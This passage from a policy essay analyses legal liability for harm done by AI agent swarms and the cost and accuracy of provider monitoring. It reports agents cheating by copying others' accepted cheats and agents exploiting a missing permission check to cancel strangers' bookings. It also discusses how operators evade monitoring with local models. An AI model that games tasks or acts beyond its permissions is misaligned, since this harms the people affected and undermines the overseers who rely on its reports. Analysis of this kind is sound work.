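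English courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. That test may work well enough here, since the bookings would have survived if any one of the three companies had acted differently. It fails when there are more contributors than were needed to cause the harm. Vaid's experiments show how easily this can happen in a swarm. In one experiment, 44% of agents cheated when they could see no accepted cheat, 96% when they could see one, and 100% when they could see three. If an agent copied a bad method after seeing it in three other owners' work, each owner could truthfully say that the agent would almost certainly have done the same without that owner's contribution.

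English law has an answer for some of these cases in the principle of "material contribution to damage", which the Taskforce's final statement describes, according to Mishcon de Reya. It applies when several parties each broke a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then has to prove only that a party's carelessness probably made a material contribution. Courts have used the principle mostly for industrial disease and medical negligence, but the UK Supreme Court has endorsed its more general use, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

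*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. If neither discharge would have been enough alone, each was necessary, and the ordinary test already works. The material contribution principle is more useful with a third plant. Say the threshold is 100 units and each plant discharges 60. Removing any one plant would still leave 120 units, so no single discharge was necessary, but each made a material contribution.

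Sometimes the claimant cannot even show who contributed to the harm. Mills & Reeve describe a separate exception from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which workers developed a cancer caused by asbestos after several employers had exposed them to it. Scientists could not establish which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The Taskforce thinks courts could also extend this exception to AI, but that is less certain because judges have kept it narrow. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer owed only its share of the damages, and Parliament reversed that rule only for this cancer.

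Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce itself warned of possible "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. Both exceptions also require every defendant to have been careless. Someone who shared a tool with a clear warning may have done nothing wrong, however much the tool contributed to the harm.

American courts have a comparable rule for missing proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet from one of the guns hit his eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not. If two companies carelessly ran the same faulty tool on the booking site at the same time, the booking service could ask a court to make each company prove that it did not cause the harm.

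When several parties are liable, American states differ on how much each must pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them, and that party may then seek a contribution from the others. California keeps this rule for financial losses. Florida has mostly abolished it, so each defendant pays only its own share, and Texas generally applies it only to a defendant with more than half of the responsibility. English law generally applies the rule to a single, indivisible loss.

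Suppose a court assigns 20% of the $400,000 loss to the company whose agent wrote the tool, 30% to the one whose agent altered it, and 50% to the one whose agent used it. Suppose also that only the first company has any money.

- California: it owes the full $400,000
- Florida or Texas: it owes 20%, or $80,000

The California rule protects the booking service if the other companies can't pay, but it could ruin a company that was only a fifth at fault. The Florida and Texas rules are fairer to that company, but they leave the booking service with $320,000 of the loss. They also make the missing records much more important, because the court has to assign a percentage of fault to each company before anyone pays.

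There may be little evidence to support those percentages. When Vaid compared the programs of agents that had cheated in one experiment, each had written original code, so comparing the code would not have shown which agent learned from which. A log of what each agent had read would help, but three separate owners would all have to keep one, and the owner with the most to hide would be the least likely to produce it. Srinivasan's presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent would relieve the victim of some of this work, but it would help little in a loose network of hobbyists' agents that copy one another's tools, because no agent coordinates the rest.

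## Whether model providers can police small customers, and at what cost

If three companies' agents together cancelled the bookings and none of the companies kept good logs, their model providers may still have the evidence. Each company probably rented its model, so a provider received every prompt its agents sent. The provider might even have been able to stop the cancellations. Any duty to monitor customers or cut them off depends on whether a provider can recognise harm in that traffic, and on how much the attempt would burden customers who do no harm.

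### What a provider can see

The framework sends the provider the full prompt with every request, usually including the text of any web page the agent has opened. In the booking case, the provider could read the line that recommended the cancellation tool, the request to use it and the website's confirmation. In Melbourne, Andrew learned about the missing check from a message that Anthropic's model wrote. An automated monitor could have read that message before he did, but by then the other customer had lost their place.

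A request to use a tool does not prove that the action was carried out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool requests from the company's API. The researchers could not tell whether the trades their model ordered took place, and they believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests. An agent that seemed to be acting alone might have had a person checking its work in the customer's own software.

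If agent 23 makes 3,000 separate requests to use the cancellation tool, the provider receives all of them, but it may see only one request if the agent writes a short program that cancels bookings in a loop. The provider also cannot see what the operator sends to other companies' models, and MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies. Even a complete record may not show whether the agent had permission to cancel the bookings.

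Anthropic has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions, so the researchers had to judge each tool request separately. They could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, because Anthropic makes that framework. This is a reason to expect more monitoring from a provider that also supplies the framework. Even a provider that supplies only the API can add up the requests under one account, since it has to bill for them, and thousands of cancellations from a two-person company would stand out.

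Most agents do more routine work. Claude, which the researchers used to classify the requests, rated only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found that 80% of the requests had at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% had some human involvement, though it tended to overestimate the latter. These figures are reassuring about the average customer, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, and a monitor that flagged them all would flag many ordinary emails. The study also left out tasks that only a few customers performed, so it could easily have missed an unusual hobbyist swarm.

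### Millions of bans, but no reported accidents

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic does not serve, and does not separate chatbot users from API customers, so it does not indicate how many people run dangerous agents.

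The appeals do not measure Anthropic's error rate either, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. A spammer with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest hobbyist may sign up with another provider instead.

The providers' misuse reports describe far fewer cases in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers spies, criminals and propagandists whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes two influence campaigns, one linked to Russia and one to Iran. OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts, and it disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

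The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). SecurityBrief reports that after earlier campaigns, Google disabled the accounts involved and used what it had learned to improve its models' safety systems.

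These reports all cover people who meant to do harm, so the absence of accidents from them is not evidence that accidents are rare. Accidents may also be harder to detect. Anthropic can sometimes catch an influence campaign early because its organisers use Claude to choose targets and write material, and the company trains its systems to recognise such work. Someone who asks an agent to get them a place in a gym class has no harmful plan to detect, so a monitor would have to recognise the moment when the agent found a missing permission check and used it.

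Several investigations began with an outsider. A tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp started the company's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one person whose agents attacked more than 1,200 shopping sites and broke into over 100 companies, spending about $50 in tokens per successful attack. A researcher at a security company discovered that swarm. Providers' own monitoring matters too, but these cases suggest that providers should make it easy for outsiders to report misuse.

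### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider has 100,000 small customers, 100 of whom run dangerous systems. Its monitor catches 90% of those 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Dangerous systems flagged: 100 × 90% = 90
- Harmless systems flagged: 99,900 × 1% = 999
- Share of flags that are right: 90 / 1,089 = about 8%

The monitor misses ten dangerous systems, and eleven out of twelve of its flags are wrong. It wrongly flags only 1% of harmless customers, but that 1% far outnumbers all the dangerous customers. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless customers.

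Self-modification makes this worse because the provider has to keep checking the same customers. If it checked every month and each check were independent, 11% of harmless customers, or about 11,000 people, would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the monitor would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly, which would spare most people but be very frustrating for professional security testers.

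A monitor's flags are much more reliable when it checks only accounts that outsiders have complained about. Suppose 200 accounts draw complaints and 20 of them are dangerous. The same monitor would flag 18 of those 20 and about two of the other 180, so 90% of its flags would be right. This is a strong argument for requiring providers to investigate complaints before requiring them to watch everyone. However, people usually complain only after the harm has begun, and the booking service cannot tell from its own logs which provider to contact.

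### What a provider could do with a flag

Suppose each of the 100 dangerous systems resembles the one in the booking case, with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $400,000 loss. Closing all the flagged accounts would cut off 90 of these systems and prevent $360,000 of expected loss a year, provided their owners did not find another model. It would also shut out 999 harmless customers. If each of them lost $1,000 in interrupted work, their total loss would be almost $1 million, nearly three times what the closures saved.

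A warning costs much less. The provider could tell all 1,089 customers that their agents seem able to change strangers' records, and suggest a limit on the number of changes. If reading the message took $20 worth of each customer's time, the warning would cost about $22,000 in total. If half of the 90 dangerous operators then paid $100 each for software that stopped their agents after ten cancellations, they would spend $4,500 and prevent about $179,000 of expected loss.

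Anthropic's listed responses to violations include warnings, suspensions and permanent bans. A provider can also control what its model returns, so it could refuse one kind of request and still serve the customer's other requests.

| Response | Effect on the 40 booking agents | Cost to a harmless customer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Helps only if a founder reads it and acts | A few minutes |
| Slower service | Gives the booking service more time to notice | Delayed work |
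| Refusing requests to cancel bookings | Stops cancellations that the provider can recognise | Agents may stop halfway through a legitimate task |
| Suspension until the customer replies | Stops every agent that uses the account | All work stops, perhaps overnight |
| Permanent closure | Stops every agent until the company finds another model | The customer has to appeal or rebuild the system |

Blocking an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent is moving a traveller from one hotel to another and the provider blocks it after it has cancelled the first room but before it has booked the second, the traveller has nowhere to stay. The provider should therefore tell the operator what it blocked and why. In the laboratory experiment, the API returned an "unknown error" instead.

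The provider could instead require a person to approve certain actions, but Anthropic argues that it is too early to require approval of every action. In its data, new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them are probably watching it instead of approving each step. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they need fewer approvals, but the data partly support its view. Requiring approval only for changes to strangers' records would avoid most of the friction.

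A provider may also flag the wrong person. Anthropic describes a thief who used one customer's stolen API key for about three weeks, and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If a hobbyist's key leaks, the provider should cancel the key and warn the owner rather than close the owner's account over someone else's crime.

Even if a provider responded perfectly to every flag, the losses prevented would justify spending only a little on detection. The $360,000 of preventable loss comes to $3.60 a year for each of the 100,000 customers. Spending $50 of employee time on each of the 1,089 flags would use up 54 cents of that $3.60. Scanning the traffic could cost far more. If a monitor added 1% to the cost of the API, it would add $2.40 a year for a hobbyist who spends $240 and $180 for a startup that spends $18,000.

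A monitor built only to catch accidents like the cancelled bookings would therefore be hard to justify. But providers already scan for deliberate misuse. Google, for example, uses classifiers (programs that sort text by type) along with protections inside the model. Extending such a system to recognise another problem should cost much less than building one. The case for monitoring would also be stronger if dangerous systems were more common or could do more damage than the one in this example.

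### Moving to a model that nobody monitors

Closing an account achieves little if the operator is running the same agents on a downloaded model an hour later. The quality of these models is now only a modest obstacle, since an agent does not need the best model for a task such as cancelling a booking. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best commercial ones by about three months on average, and the gap was still a matter of months in late 2026.

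Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The largest downloadable models have about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model needs about 500 gigabytes of memory. The Mac Minis that hobbyists were buying for their agents in early 2026 had at most 64 gigabytes. A hobbyist can run a smaller, weaker model at home or rent a large one from a hosting company. If they rent, a company can again see the traffic and close the account, although it may not be looking for problems.

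There is some evidence that operators combine models. The automated attack that Otto describes used both commercial and self-hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may choose different models for different stages of their work. An operator who already had a local model running would lose some capability if a provider closed their account, but could probably continue.

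Other evidence suggests that people will go to some trouble to keep using commercial models. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but the people behind two propaganda campaigns there reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. China's strategy for such campaigns emphasises downloadable Chinese models, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and OpenAI could not determine why these two used ChatGPT. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own AI, relied on commercial models whose safety rules it had bypassed. The trade in stolen API keys is further evidence, since few people would buy a stolen key if a free model served them equally well.

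This evidence comes mostly from providers, who can't observe people who have moved entirely to local models. It also concerns determined wrongdoers and doesn't measure what careless hobbyists do after a ban. A hobbyist who just wants to book a gym class may give up, open another account or spend a weekend installing a local model.

Monitoring prevents less harm when dangerous operators switch to unmonitored models, but it may still prevent some. If a third of the 90 dangerous operators switched and remained as dangerous as before, closing all 90 operators' accounts would prevent $240,000 of expected loss instead of $360,000. Operators have much less reason to switch if a provider asks for a limit on cancellations than if it closes their accounts.

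### State laws for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws place duties on large developers but not on hobbyists. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. The duties in Illinois's SB 315 also apply only to large developers.

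A startup would be unlikely to cross these thresholds by accident. The retraining run in the earlier European example used 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and 10²⁶ is about 17 million times as many. The two founders in the booking case could run 4,000 agents instead of 40 and still have no duties under these laws.

The laws also do little to make large developers police small customers. SB 53 requires a developer to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, but KQED points out that the public may not hear about it. The cancelled bookings would not be serious enough to count as such an incident.

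Governor Gavin Newsom objected to this focus on size when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The booking case partly supports him, because a small company caused the loss. But the company rented its model from a large developer, so a rule for large developers could still affect the company's agents by changing how the developer trains the model and monitors its use.

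### What small builders would have to pay

Startup and open-source groups also opposed SB 1047. Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, and more than 100 startup founders argued in 2024 that the people who misuse a model should be held responsible, not its developer. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI warned that the bill could harm open-source development. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

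Small builders do not all have the same interests, though. Y Combinator's argument protects startups that train models but places responsibility on startups that run agents. The company in the booking case might prefer a law that made its provider pay.

Laws without a size threshold, such as California's AB 316, affect small builders more directly. AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet called the bill premature and said it would stifle innovation. TechNet added that the bill risked imposing strict liability and encouraging frivolous lawsuits. The committee replied that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and that opponents had not explained why anyone should escape liability by blaming a tool.

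The committee was right about the text, but even a successful defence costs money. A company with $30,000 cannot afford to fight a weak claim if doing so costs $50,000. This is a general problem with litigation, and letting defendants blame the AI would not solve it.

The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from Europe and concern high-risk systems. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a high-risk system worth about €170,000 into line with the proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system (written procedures for controlling its work) would also need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, used such figures to warn that one high-risk system could cost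 a small business up to €400,000.

The study's researchers replied that the larger figure applied only to companies without an existing quality system. That reply works for a maker of medical devices, but a two-person startup probably has no such system. The final Act lets the smallest companies meet some of these requirements in a simplified way, and it does not treat the 40 booking agents as high-risk. The estimates are therefore a reason not to extend the high-risk rules to every hobbyist's agent, but they don't measure what hobbyists pay now.

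Small builders could suffer more from how providers respond to their own liability. Suppose a provider had to pay for all the harm its customers' agents caused. Averaged over 100,000 customers, the expected loss from the 100 dangerous systems is only $4 each per year, which a provider could easily add to its prices. But a flagged account has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has an expected loss of $4,000 a year, so the expected loss from a flagged account is $331. That is more than the $240 a year a hobbyist pays, so a liable provider would have a reason to close every flagged hobbyist's account, even though most are harmless. It would probably keep flagged startups, which pay $18,000 a year. It would have less reason to close hobbyists' accounts if customers could easily clear a flag, for instance by showing that software outside their agents' control limits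 what the agents can change.
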